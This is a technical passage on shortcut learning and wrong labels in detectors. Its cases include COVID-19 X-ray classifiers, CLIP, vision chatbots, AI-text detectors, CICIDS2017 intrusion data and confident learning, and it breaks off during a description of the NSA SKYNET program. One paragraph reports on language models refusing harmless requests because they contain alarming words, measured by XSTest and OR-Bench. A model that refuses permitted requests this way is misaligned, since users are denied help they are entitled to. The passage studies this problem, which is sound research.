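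The researchers then looked for the shortcuts directly. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the score, sometimes highlighted the lungs but also text markers, arrows and the edges of the image. To test whether the markers affected the score, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted log odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had far less effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. These are single examples, not average effects, but they show that a medically meaningless change can switch the model's prediction from confidently negative to confidently positive.

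Testing a detector at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their collections. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is linked to the disease at both the training and test hospitals, a detector can use it and still pass the test.

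A detector can also use signs of treatment as a shortcut. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, with a tube that drains the air. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a pneumothorax detector trained on the NIH images. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many missed cases had no drain. The detector's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its precision was 90% for cases with a drain and 60% for those without. Since 80% of the test cases had drains, the overall AUROC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

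When a network uses chest drains as a cue for pneumothorax, the main danger is a missed case, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. But the drain can also cause false alarms in patients whose lung has recovered. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the network's confidence in a pneumothorax was consistently higher on images with a drain, including those without a pneumothorax. Patients with drains may differ in other visible ways, so this comparison does not isolate the drain's effect, but the researchers took it as strong support for the idea that the network was using the drain.

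### Shortcuts in newer vision models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a network that is trained on a very large dataset and can be adapted to many tasks. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that more data does not necessarily remove shortcuts. A fault in a foundation model can affect every detector built on it.

Researchers call a correct answer that rests on an irrelevant cue a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended cues. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects in foundation models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, again combining NIH images with the web collection, which this time supplied both positive and negative examples. The detector's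 accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, and its false-alarm rate was 14%.

That rate was an average of two very different ones. The detector made no errors on the 45 negative test images from the NIH but raised false alarms on 10 of the 25 (40%) from the web collection. The sample is small, but the web images were more varied and, in the researchers' view, more like those in real use.

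To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues examined why PubMedCLIP represented two positive X-rays as similar. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two images is calculated by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding the results. The researchers traced this sum back through the network to pairs of image regions. Much of the similarity came from text on both X-rays rather than from the lungs. CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP was adapted, also relied on text, matching two pictures of rubbish trucks partly by a logo in the corner. Adding the logo to every test image reduced CLIP's accuracy on eight types of truck from 85.0% to 80.5%.

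Kauffmann and colleagues attribute such effects less to the data than to the training method. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so any text in a picture helps it. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by comparing altered copies of the same picture, relied on the truck itself. The argument is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because CLIP learned from pictures with captions and the others from pictures alone. The training method affects which of the shortcuts in a biased collection a network learns.

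Chatbots that can answer questions about images have similar faults. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured their false-alarm rate, or how often they reported an object that wasn't there. For each target object, a language model suggested things that often appear alongside it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked images without the target by how clearly they showed the companion object. The researchers asked each chatbot whether the target was in the highest- and lowest-ranked images.

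Llama-3.2 falsely reported a fire hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in unrelated scenes. Across the test, misleading cues raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of false detections 26-fold. The researchers selected the most influential cue for each object, so these ratios describe bad cases rather than typical ones. However, they found significant effects in every model they tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026.

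Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 misleading cues from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. An open umbrella, for example, can lead a model to report rain on a sunny day. On the original questions, all 15 models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. These scores exaggerate the problem because the researchers chose questions that a strong model had failed. On newly generated images with the same cues, accuracy ranged from 23% to 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. This comparison is fairer but still over-represents difficult cases, because the researchers kept a cue only if it clearly reduced the accuracy of at least one of three models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to their successors.

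### Dialect, second languages and alarming words

In text, a word or writing style can mislead a detector like darkness in the weapon images. Suppose the word "kill" occurs in 40% of the dangerous requests in a training set and 2% of the harmless ones. Its presence then multiplies the odds that a request is classed as dangerous by 20. For a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process, this could raise the odds from 1 to 10 to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. A person would understand the question from the rest of the sentence, but a detector that learned mainly from individual words would still raise an alert.

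When a detector relies on a way of speaking as a cue, its false alarms fall mainly on the people who speak that way, much as face recognition produces more false matches for some groups. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) examined collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensive language. Tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive, and classifiers trained on these collections reproduced the pattern on other tweets.

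In a further experiment, Sap and colleagues told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, and these annotators were less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that some of the bias came from annotators misreading the dialect rather than from the choice of tweets. If so, adding more tweets in the dialect would not solve the problem unless the annotators also labelled them differently.

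Tools that try to detect machine-written text have wrongly flagged essays by people writing in a second language. Many early tools relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave the *i*-th of *N* words a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, given the words before it, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A text has a perplexity of 20 if a language model gives every word in it a probability of 1 in 20. Machine-written text tends to have a low perplexity, because language models favour probable words. But people with a limited vocabulary also use common words in common combinations. A detector with a perplexity threshold suited to fluent writers may therefore classify a language learner's essay as machine-written.

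In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested AI detectors on essays from an English test for foreign students and essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors wrongly flagged far more of the language learners' essays. When the researchers had a chatbot enrich the vocabulary of the learners' essays, the detectors flagged many fewer of them, and when the researchers simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more. This is good evidence that the detectors were using word choice as a cue. It doesn't show what was in their training data, so a shortage of essays by language learners is only a likely explanation for the false alarms.

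Results from 2023 no longer apply to every detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports much lower false-alarm rates for some newer ones. An accusation of cheating based on an old or unnamed detector is therefore much weaker than one based on a well-tested current tool. But a detector with a low average rate can still have a high rate for a small group of writers, so a school would need to know the rate for language learners.

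Language models can also raise false alarms by refusing harmless requests. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, and a model may learn to respond to alarming words instead of the request's meaning. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) measures this using harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, along with contrasting requests that a model should refuse. Without the second group, a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score.

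*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers many more cases, using language models to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that still look suspicious. In its tests, models that refused more of the harmful requests tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. This could result from a low threshold for refusing as much as from a shortcut. It would be stronger evidence of a shortcut if a model refused a request about killing a process but answered the same request with "stop" in place of "kill".

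### Removing a known cue

The most direct fix is to collect a sample in which the cue doesn't predict the label. For the weapon detector, that means the same share of night images among threats as among harmless objects. In the pneumonia experiment, equalizing disease rates at the two hospitals eliminated the measurable gap between internal and external test results. In the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. They had found that better data mattered much more than a better network design.

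Developers can only balance the cues they know about. An even mix of hospitals doesn't ensure an even mix of scanners within each one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check for particular cues, using networks that each detect only one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the property is a possible shortcut. In this test, sharpness and contrast both predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely used public collection. Neither shortcut was detected in three collections that medical professionals had curated, though those could still contain others.

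If collecting new images is too expensive, developers can reweight the ones they have. The weapon collection has four groups: 900 threats at night, 100 threats by day, 100 harmless images at night and 900 by day. If each image in the two small groups counts nine times in the training loss, all four groups have equal total weight. Threats then make up half of the weighted night images instead of 90%, so darkness no longer predicts a threat.

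Reweighting requires a record of the cue for every training image, and it can't help when a group has no images. In the first COVID-19 collection of DeGrave and colleagues, no positive images came from the NIH, so there were none to give more weight. Some methods that train a network to ignore an image's source fail for the same reason. When source and diagnosis coincide perfectly, removing all information about the source would also remove all information about the diagnosis.

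Worst-group training adjusts the weights as it goes. In place of the average loss over all images, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(\theta),$$

where θ stands for the network's settings and *L<sub>g</sub>* for the average loss in group *g*. Suppose the loss is 0.1 in both large groups of weapon images and 1.2 in both small ones. The overall average is a reassuring 0.21, but worst-group training concentrates on the 1.2. Developers must still know the groups. A large network may also memorise the 200 images in the small groups, so that their training loss falls close to zero while the detector goes on using darkness for new images.

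Retraining the last layer needs less information, because the cue must be known only for a small set of examples rather than for the whole training collection. The developer keeps the network's features and refits only the final weights, using a small set in which the cue is balanced. The method assumes that the network already computes useful features of the target but gives them too little weight. That may be true of some X-ray detectors, since the saliency maps of DeGrave and colleagues sometimes highlighted the lungs. It is less likely for the models that Kauffmann and colleagues tested on pictures of fish, because those models represented the people holding the fish and largely suppressed the fish.

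Another option is to remove the cue from the network itself. Kauffmann and colleagues deleted the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Its accuracy on trucks with the added logo recovered from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original pictures. Stojnić and colleagues trained an extra layer to hide an image's JPEG settings, which required knowing those settings. The layer also reduced sensitivity to the camera and to other traces of processing, although earlier research had found that suppressing one bias could strengthen others.

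### Looking for an unknown cue

All of these methods work best when somebody has already identified the cue. Finding the cues is especially difficult with a chatbot, because nobody has a list of all the associations it has learned (*SPELUNKA*, 2026). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to search for hidden groups in medical images. In one, experts list the important groups in advance and label them, but they will miss any group they don't think of. In another, an auditor looks through the errors for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains, but rare patterns are easy to overlook.

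The third way is to let a program group the images by their features and compare error rates between the groups. On the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of the cases in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, which would have given an auditor a strong hint that the errors were related to drains. On a set of bone X-rays, the program did not separate the known subgroups well. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a more general weakness. Training encourages networks to discard differences in how images were acquired, so the features may not show the difference that causes the errors. Comparing error rates by age, sex or other recorded attributes won't reveal that difference either if no one recorded it.

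Some fixes don't require developers to identify the misleading cue. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) compared detectors trained on a label for the whole X-ray with detectors whose training images also had more detailed annotations. The detailed annotations reduced shortcut learning and improved diagnosis, especially on images from other sources. Developers still need to know what the disease looks like, and the annotation takes many more hours of expert work.

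A broader method is to vary many irrelevant properties during training. Stojnić and colleagues found that combining random colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion made networks much less sensitive to image processing and camera settings. But these changes could also erase evidence that a detector needs, such as a faint shadow on a lung.

Yang and colleagues tried to make a chatbot less susceptible to misleading cues in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images with some of their 124 cues and tested it on others. Accuracy on the unseen cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Instructions alone were less effective. A warning about misleading features raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16% to 42%, about the level of guessing, and Hosseini and colleagues found little benefit even when they named the cue in the prompt. However, fine-tuning reduced the model's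 overall performance by about 14%. Companion objects and backgrounds are often useful evidence, so a model trained to discount them can lose accuracy on ordinary images.

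## Wrong labels in the training data

Every label in the example of the night-time weapon images was correct, but real collections also contain wrong labels. The damage these cause depends more on their pattern than on their number. A detector can work well even if a fifth of its training labels are wrong at random, but a few dozen wrong labels on one kind of harmless object can make it raise a false alarm every time that object appears.

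### Where wrong labels come from

Crowd workers, who label items online for small payments, do much of the labelling. Some game the system to earn more (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023, *AQuA*). Honest workers also make many mistakes, even on easy tasks. For CIFAR-10N, three people labelled each of the CIFAR-10 photographs. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of wrong labels at 17.2% for one person's answers and 9.0% for the three people's combined answers. At least one of the three was wrong on 40.2% of the images.

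Experts do better on average, but some cases are ambiguous. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that radiologists make errors in 3% to 5% of their daily work and disagree with each other in nearly 25% of cases on certain tasks. They would still disagree on some of those cases if they had more time per image.

Automatic labelling is cheaper than labelling by hand, but developers write a rule that a program applies to every example, so a flaw in the rule produces the same mistake many times. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that marks a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". That rule would mislabel a review that calls the film "far from pleasant". In the paper's 19 collections with rule-based labels, the share of wrong labels ranged from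 3% to 50%.

Labels can also go out of date. Goswami and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose definition has changed so often that many labels in older datasets no longer match current guidelines. Other labels, such as past arrests, have always recorded something other than the target.

Labels for camera detectors usually include a box around the object, which allows more kinds of error. An annotator may overlook a pistol, mark a phone as a pistol, or draw a box where there is no object. A missing box mainly trains the detector to miss guns, while the other two errors train it to raise false alarms.

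### Three patterns of label noise

Researchers call wrong labels label noise, and they distinguish three patterns according to what affects the chance of an error:

- In uniform noise, every example has the same chance of a wrong label. An annotator who sometimes presses the wrong key produces noise of this kind.
- In class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the true class. If "gun" is the default answer on a labelling form, a skipped question gives a harmless clip the wrong label but a gun clip the right one.
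- In input-dependent noise, the chance depends on the example itself. Annotators will mark a toy pistol as a gun more often than an umbrella, although both are harmless. The annotators who misread tweets in African American English as offensive also produced noise of this kind.

A short calculation shows what a detector learns from such labels. Take a group of inputs that look alike to the detector, and let *p* be the true probability that one of them is a threat. Let *r*<sub>0</sub> be the share of harmless items that annotators mark as threats, and *r*<sub>1</sub> the share of threats that they mark as harmless. The label "threat" then appears on correctly labelled threats, which make up *p*(1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>) of the group, and on wrongly labelled harmless items, which make up (1 − *p*)*r*<sub>0</sub>. Training pulls the score towards the total share of "threat" labels, so the detector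 learns

$$q=p(1-r_1)+(1-p)r_0=r_0+(1-r_0-r_1)\,p.$$

With *r*<sub>0</sub> = 0.3 and *r*<sub>1</sub> = 0.1, this becomes *q* = 0.3 + 0.6*p*. An input that is certainly harmless gets a confidence of 30%, and a certain threat gets 90%. If the threshold is *q* = 0.5, the detector raises an alert whenever *p* is at least 1/3, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5. It therefore raises alerts on inputs with *p* between 1/3 and 1/2, which are probably harmless. Out of 100 inputs with *p* = 0.4, all raise an alert, and about 60 of the alerts are false. If the two noise rates were swapped, alerts would start only at *p* = 2/3, and the detector would miss threats instead.

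This damage is reversible. As long as *r*<sub>0</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub> is less than 1, an input with a higher *p* always gets a higher *q*, so the detector still ranks inputs in the right order. A developer who knows the two rates can move the threshold to 0.6, which corresponds to *p* = 0.5, or recover the true probability from

$$p=\frac{q-r_0}{1-r_0-r_1}.$$

Uniform noise is milder still. If both rates equal *r*, and *r* is below one half, then *q* = 0.5 exactly where *p* = 0.5, so a threshold of 50% needs no correction. But the noise narrows the range of scores. At *r* = 0.2 they run only from 0.2 to 0.8, so a detector with a threshold of 0.15, chosen to avoid missing any gun, would raise an alert on every input. The difference in score between a harmless input and a threat also shrinks to 60% of what it was. Measuring this smaller difference equally well takes roughly 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times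 as many training examples, which may be expensive but does make up for the lost precision.

More data does not help with input-dependent noise. Suppose annotators mark 60% of toy guns as guns and label everything else correctly. For toy guns, *p* is 0 and *r*<sub>0</sub> is 0.6, so *q* = 0.6. A detector that fits the labels perfectly gives every toy gun a confidence of 60%, so at a threshold of 50% every one raises a false alarm. If toy guns appear in 100 out of 10,000 harmless clips, only 60 labels are wrong, or 0.6% of the harmless total. Another 10,000 clips from the same annotators would only bring the score closer to 60%. The developer could raise the threshold to 65%, but then the detector would miss real guns in blurred footage that score between 50% and 65%.

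### How networks memorise wrong labels

The formula assumes that the detector can't tell a wrongly labelled clip from the correctly labelled clips that resemble it. A large network often can, because it can memorise individual examples. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2017 by training image networks on entirely random labels, which the networks fitted even though there was no pattern to learn. In the same year, Rolnick and colleagues found that networks could still learn the right pattern when random labels far outnumbered correct ones.

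The two findings are compatible because a network tends to learn the pattern shared by correctly labelled images early in training and the individual errors late. Thousands of correctly labelled cat images push the network's settings in a similar direction, while random errors push them in many different directions and largely cancel out.

Li, Fan and colleagues followed this process on the noisiest set of labels in CIFAR-10N, where 40.2% are wrong. They trained two image networks for 40 rounds and saved copies along the way. After two rounds, the loss was clearly higher on examples with wrong labels than on the others. After 40 rounds, the networks predicted at least 99% of the wrong labels, and the loss on those examples was nearly as low as on the rest. By then, the networks' accuracy on new images had fallen from its peak, so stopping earlier would have limited the damage.

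A memorised error probably causes few false alarms unless similar examples appear again. But a school's camera films the same corridor every day. If footage of a caretaker's drill was labelled "gun" and added to the training data, later frames of the same drill could score close to 100% instead of the moderate score the formula would predict.

Goswami and colleagues added four patterns of artificial noise to 2%, 10% or 40% of the labels in a range of public datasets and trained ordinary networks on them. They concluded that most networks were reasonably robust, mainly because training on cleaned data usually gave similar results. The noise did lower performance, though. On CIFAR-10, a score combining precision and recall across classes fell from 74.3 without added noise to 63.2 with uniform noise and 57.7 with input-dependent noise.

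The same score stayed above 99 with every pattern of noise on a collection of credit-card transactions. But the score weights each class by its size, and nearly all card transactions are legitimate, so it would hardly change even if fraud detection became much worse.

### Network attacks and malware

CICIDS2017, a public collection of network traffic from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is a well-documented case of systematic label errors in security data. Researchers widely use it to train and compare detectors of network attacks. Its creators simulated five days of ordinary use and attacks on a test network. A program called CICFlowMeter then grouped the packets into more than 2.8 million flows. Each flow should represent one connection between two computers and has about 80 measurements, such as its duration and number of packets.

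The labelling rule gave an attack's label to every flow between the attacker's address and the victim's address during the hours of the attack, whatever the flow contained. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, examined the raw traffic and the program's source code to check the labels, and found that many "attacks" were connections in which the attacker never sent any data. Some connections had failed because the attack had already brought the server down, and others because the controller of an infected computer had rejected them. The table shows how many flows kept their label once the researchers required the attacker to have sent data.

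| Attack label | Flows before the check | Flows after the check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web attack, password guessing | 1,365 | 151 |
| Web attack, cross-site scripting | 679 | 27 |
| Botnet | 2,208 | 738 |
| Slowhttptest (server overload) | 5,109 | 1,742 |

An attacker's empty connections look much like anyone else's. Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and examined which measurements it relied on. With the original labels, it identified botnet traffic by the presence of reset packets, which computers send to break off or refuse a connection, so it had learned to recognise failed connections. A detector like this could raise an alert whenever ordinary software fails to reach its server, although the researchers did not test that on another network.

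CICFlowMeter had also split connections in the wrong place. In the standard internet protocol TCP, a connection ends when both sides have sent a closing packet, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow after the first one. The few packets left over became a separate flow with the same label as the original connection. These fragments made up 25.9% of the collection. They contained no sign of an attack, but the random forest could still identify the attack they came from using irrelevant traces of the attack software, such as the length of packet headers.

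Engelen and colleagues corrected the program and the labels, which changed more than 20% of the original flows. After retraining, precision rose from 92% to 100% for botnet traffic and from 70% to 100% for password guessing. The share of botnet flows detected rose from 45% to 99%. Overall accuracy stayed at 99% because the affected attacks were rare. Some of the improvement comes from correcting the test labels as well as the training labels. Some of the earlier errors confused one attack with another, so they were not false alarms.

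Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) later reported previously undocumented errors in both CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, and published a rebuilt version. Lanvin and colleagues, in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances it makes*, found attacks that had not been labelled correctly. A detector trained on this data would learn to ignore those attacks. *Network Intrusion Detection: A Comprehensive Analysis of CIC-IDS2017* describes another rebuilt version, on which every algorithm tested performed better than on the original.

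Even the corrected data need further cleaning. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) removed 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows from the version by Liu and colleagues. Some were exact duplicates, and others had the same measurements as another flow but a different label. No detector that works from those measurements could classify both flows correctly. These audits leave little doubt that the faults exist, but they all cover research data and don't show how many commercial products were trained on data with these faults.

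Malware researchers often take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines. A typical rule counts a program as malware if at least a certain number of engines flag it. The number chosen can greatly change how many programs are labelled malware. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) used sets of apps that had disappeared from Google's app store and that both VirusTotal and a second tool rated as suspicious. The set contained 62,093 apps when at least one VirusTotal engine had to flag an app, and 19,027 when at least five did.

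A vote removes errors only if the engines err independently. If 60 engines each wrongly flag 1% of harmless programs at random, the chance that five or more flag a given harmless program is about 1 in 3,000. But if five engines use the same faulty rule, every harmless program that matches the rule gets five votes. The errors then fall on one kind of program, as with the toy guns. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues report that in 2022 Wang and colleagues found errors in Android malware collections with VirusTotal labels, and reduced them with a method called confident learning.

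### Confident learning step by step

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. The method first splits the data into parts and scores each part with a network trained on the others, so no network scores an example whose label it could have memorised. The table gives invented results for ten clips.

| Clip | Label | Confidence in "gun" | Confidence in "harmless" |
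|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | gun | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | gun | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | gun | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| D | gun | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| E | gun | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| F | harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| G | harmless | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| H | harmless | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| I | harmless | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| J | harmless | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Next, the method sets the threshold for each class to the network's average confidence in that class among the clips with that label. For "gun" this is the average of the first five values in the gun column, 0.70. For "harmless" it is 0.66. A class that the network is generally less sure about gets a lower threshold.

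The method then counts each clip under the class whose threshold it reaches, or under the class with the higher confidence if it reaches both. Clips A to D count as guns and F to H as harmless, which matches their labels. Clip E is labelled "gun" but has a confidence of 0.90 for "harmless", so it is probably harmless. Clip J is labelled "harmless" but has a confidence of 0.80 for "gun", so it is probably a gun. Clip I reaches neither threshold and is not counted, although a simple comparison of label and prediction would have flagged it.

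| | Probably a gun | Probably harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Label "gun" | 4 | 1 |
| Label "harmless" | 1 | 3 |

The second row adds up to only four because clip I is missing, so the method scales it up to five, the true number of clips labelled "harmless". The row then contains 1.25 guns and 3.75 harmless clips. This brings the estimated total of harmless clips to 4.75, one of which is labelled "gun", so *r*<sub>0</sub> is 1/4.75, or 21%. Of the estimated 5.25 guns, 1.25 are labelled "harmless", so *r*<sub>1</sub> is 1.25/5.25, or 24%. These estimates are very rough with only ten clips, but real collections contain thousands. Finally, the developer removes clips E and J or sends them to a person to check, then retrains the detector.

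Northcutt and colleagues reported that confident learning outperformed other recent methods on CIFAR-10. Goswami and colleagues ranked it last of four methods across their datasets, although it came first in some cases, such as credit-card fraud with class-dependent noise. Goswami and colleagues deliberately limited how much they tuned each method, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chaudhry and colleagues criticized confident learning for overlooking many wrong labels, although it flags few correct ones by mistake.

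### Newer ways to find wrong labels

Confident learning requires several additional training runs. A cheaper approach uses the fact that networks memorise errors late. The area-under-the-margin method, one of the four that Goswami and colleagues compared, takes the confidence in the given label, subtracts the highest confidence in any other label, and averages the result over *T* points during training:

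$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_t(x)_y-\max_{c\neq y}f_t(x)_c\right).$$

Suppose a phone is labelled "gun", and the network's confidence in "gun" is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 at three points in training. The margins are −0.8, −0.4 and +0.8. The last margin is typical of a correct label, but the average of the three is −0.13, which is low enough to make the label suspect.

A developer who has only the finished network cannot get the early confidences or the loss in a useful form. The method of Li, Fan and colleagues is meant for this case. For each training example, it computes the gradient, which shows how to change each of the network's settings to lower the loss on that example. Memorising a label makes these changes small but largely preserves their pattern, so the method ignores their overall size and compares the pattern with the average for each class. It then relabels the example as the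 closest other class, recomputes the pattern, and flags the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the original pattern fitted the original class.

Checking whether the trained network disagreed with a label found at most 1% of the wrong labels in the noisiest set of CIFAR-10N labels. The gradient method found 61% to 72% of them, and 97% to 98% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On a version with 100 classes, it found less than half of the wrong labels. When Li, Fan and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained, accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points across 22 combinations of data, noise and network. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by no more than two points. Confident learning achieved a similar gain but needed about 100 times as much computation to find the errors. These results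 come from a preliminary paper and concern recognition in general, not false alarms.

Chaudhry and colleagues also examine the features the network computes just before its answer. They argue that the last layers memorise wrong labels most readily, so these features may still separate the true classes. Their method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features and flags an example if its features are sufficiently more probable under the other class than under the class it is labelled as. In one test on medical images, correcting the labels and retraining reduced errors by 33.8%.

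A network can also learn to find label errors from errors made on purpose. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, took images with outlined objects and randomly deleted some outlines, changed the class of others and added outlines where there was no object. They then trained a second network to find the changes. They found 459 real errors in Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes. This approach suits camera detectors because it covers missing and invented objects, but random changes may not resemble the mistakes people make.

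Most of these methods can mistake a rare but correct example for an error. Chibane and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which one class made up 10% of the examples and each class had five wrong labels. The ten labels that an ordinary method ranked as least reliable were all in the rare class, because the network was underconfident about that class. Once they calibrated the network, the ten lowest-ranked labels came from both classes. In their tests on the 19 collections with rule-based labels, calibrating the network before cleaning the data and retraining led to significantly better results.

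Cleaning a gun detector's training data can remove correctly labelled examples of harmless look-alikes. If the data contains only five clarinets, all labelled "harmless", a network trained on so few may mistake them for rifles, and the cleaning method may then flag their labels as errors. Deleting these examples would create the coverage gap that the developers had tried to avoid.

### When cleaning does not help

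The Google Play study by Dobles Montalvan and colleagues is the clearest case of cleaning failing to improve a model. They used 870,514 apps, each labelled by whether it had disappeared from the store between two observations. Researchers had used these labels to train a model that predicts which apps Google will remove for breaking its rules. The labels are often wrong for that purpose, because some developers withdraw their own apps and some spam apps stay in the store for a long time.

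The researchers flagged suspicious apps in three ways: by unusual features, by disagreement with the most similar apps, and by disagreement with a simple classifier. They removed the flagged apps from the training data, retrained the model, and tested it on unchanged data.

| Apps removed from training | Number | AUROC | Precision | Share of removed apps detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.791 | 76.4% | 70.4% |
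| Flagged by all three methods | 5,288 | 0.790 | 76.4% | 70.3% |
| Unusual features | 30,430 | 0.788 | 76.4% | 70.2% |
| Disagreement with similar apps | 162,690 | 0.785 | 75.6% | 71.8% |
| Disagreement with the classifier | 185,451 | 0.768 | 72.5% | 75.0% |

No version had a higher AUROC than the original. With the most aggressive cleaning, the share of wrong alerts rose from 23.6% to 27.5%. One probable reason is that the classifier flagged many harmless apps that were still in the store but looked like removed ones. Without these apps to train on, the model would have been less likely to learn to give similar apps a low score.

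Many of the labels flagged by all three methods were probably wrong. When Dobles Montalvan and colleagues trained a model on 3,021 of those apps alone, its AUROC on the test data was 0.25, below the 0.5 of random guessing. The model ranked the apps backwards, as the formula predicts for a group in which *r*<sub>0</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub> exceeds 1. But apps flagged by all three methods made up less than 1% of the data, too few to affect the overall result. The larger flagged groups contained too many difficult apps with correct labels. The test labels contained the same kind of errors, so the study may underestimate the benefit of cleaning.

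These differences probably explain why Li, Fan and colleagues found large gains and there were none in the Google Play study. In the photograph experiments, 5% to 60% of the labels were wrong, the networks had memorised nearly all of them, and the test labels were mostly correct.

Methods that look for disagreement between labels and predictions can also make a systematic error worse. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 toy guns were wrongly labelled as guns. A network trained on similar clips gives each toy gun a gun confidence of about 60%. A filter that deletes every clip whose label differs from the prediction would keep the 60 wrong labels and delete the 40 correct ones. After retraining, the gun confidence for toy guns would rise from 60% towards 100%. Confident learning, with the thresholds from the ten-clip example, would also keep the 60 wrong labels. It would flag none of the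 toy guns, because 60% is below the gun threshold of 70%.

Finding such errors requires comparing the labels with other evidence. Engelen and colleagues discovered the empty attack connections by reconstructing the labelling rule and inspecting the traffic. Once they knew what was wrong with the rule, they could correct all the affected labels at once.

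## Labels taken from past decisions and a few known cases

A label can be an accurate record and still not identify the threat. A police file may correctly state that officers arrested someone, but the person may be innocent, and many offenders never appear in such a file. A detector trained on arrests learns to predict arrests. A record used this way is a proxy label, because it stands in for something nobody observed directly. Checking the label against the original file won't reveal the problem, because the two match.

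### Seven known couriers

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched phone records for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of internal slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked, describes how analysts tested it. They had seven known examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card, and wanted to find similar pairs among about 55 million in Pakistan. They described each phone's calls and travel with 80 measurements.

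To test a detector with so few examples, the analysts held back each of the seven courier phones in turn, trained on the other six, and compared the held-back phone's score with those of phones drawn at random. They assumed that the random phones were harmless, which is reasonable when couriers are so rare.

One method scored each phone by its distance from the average of the known couriers. Another used a random forest, as Engelen and colleagues did for network attacks. To get more training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The table gives the false-alarm rate at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by each courier's position in the ranking, so higher is better.

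| Training examples | Method | False-alarm rate | Mean reciprocal rank |
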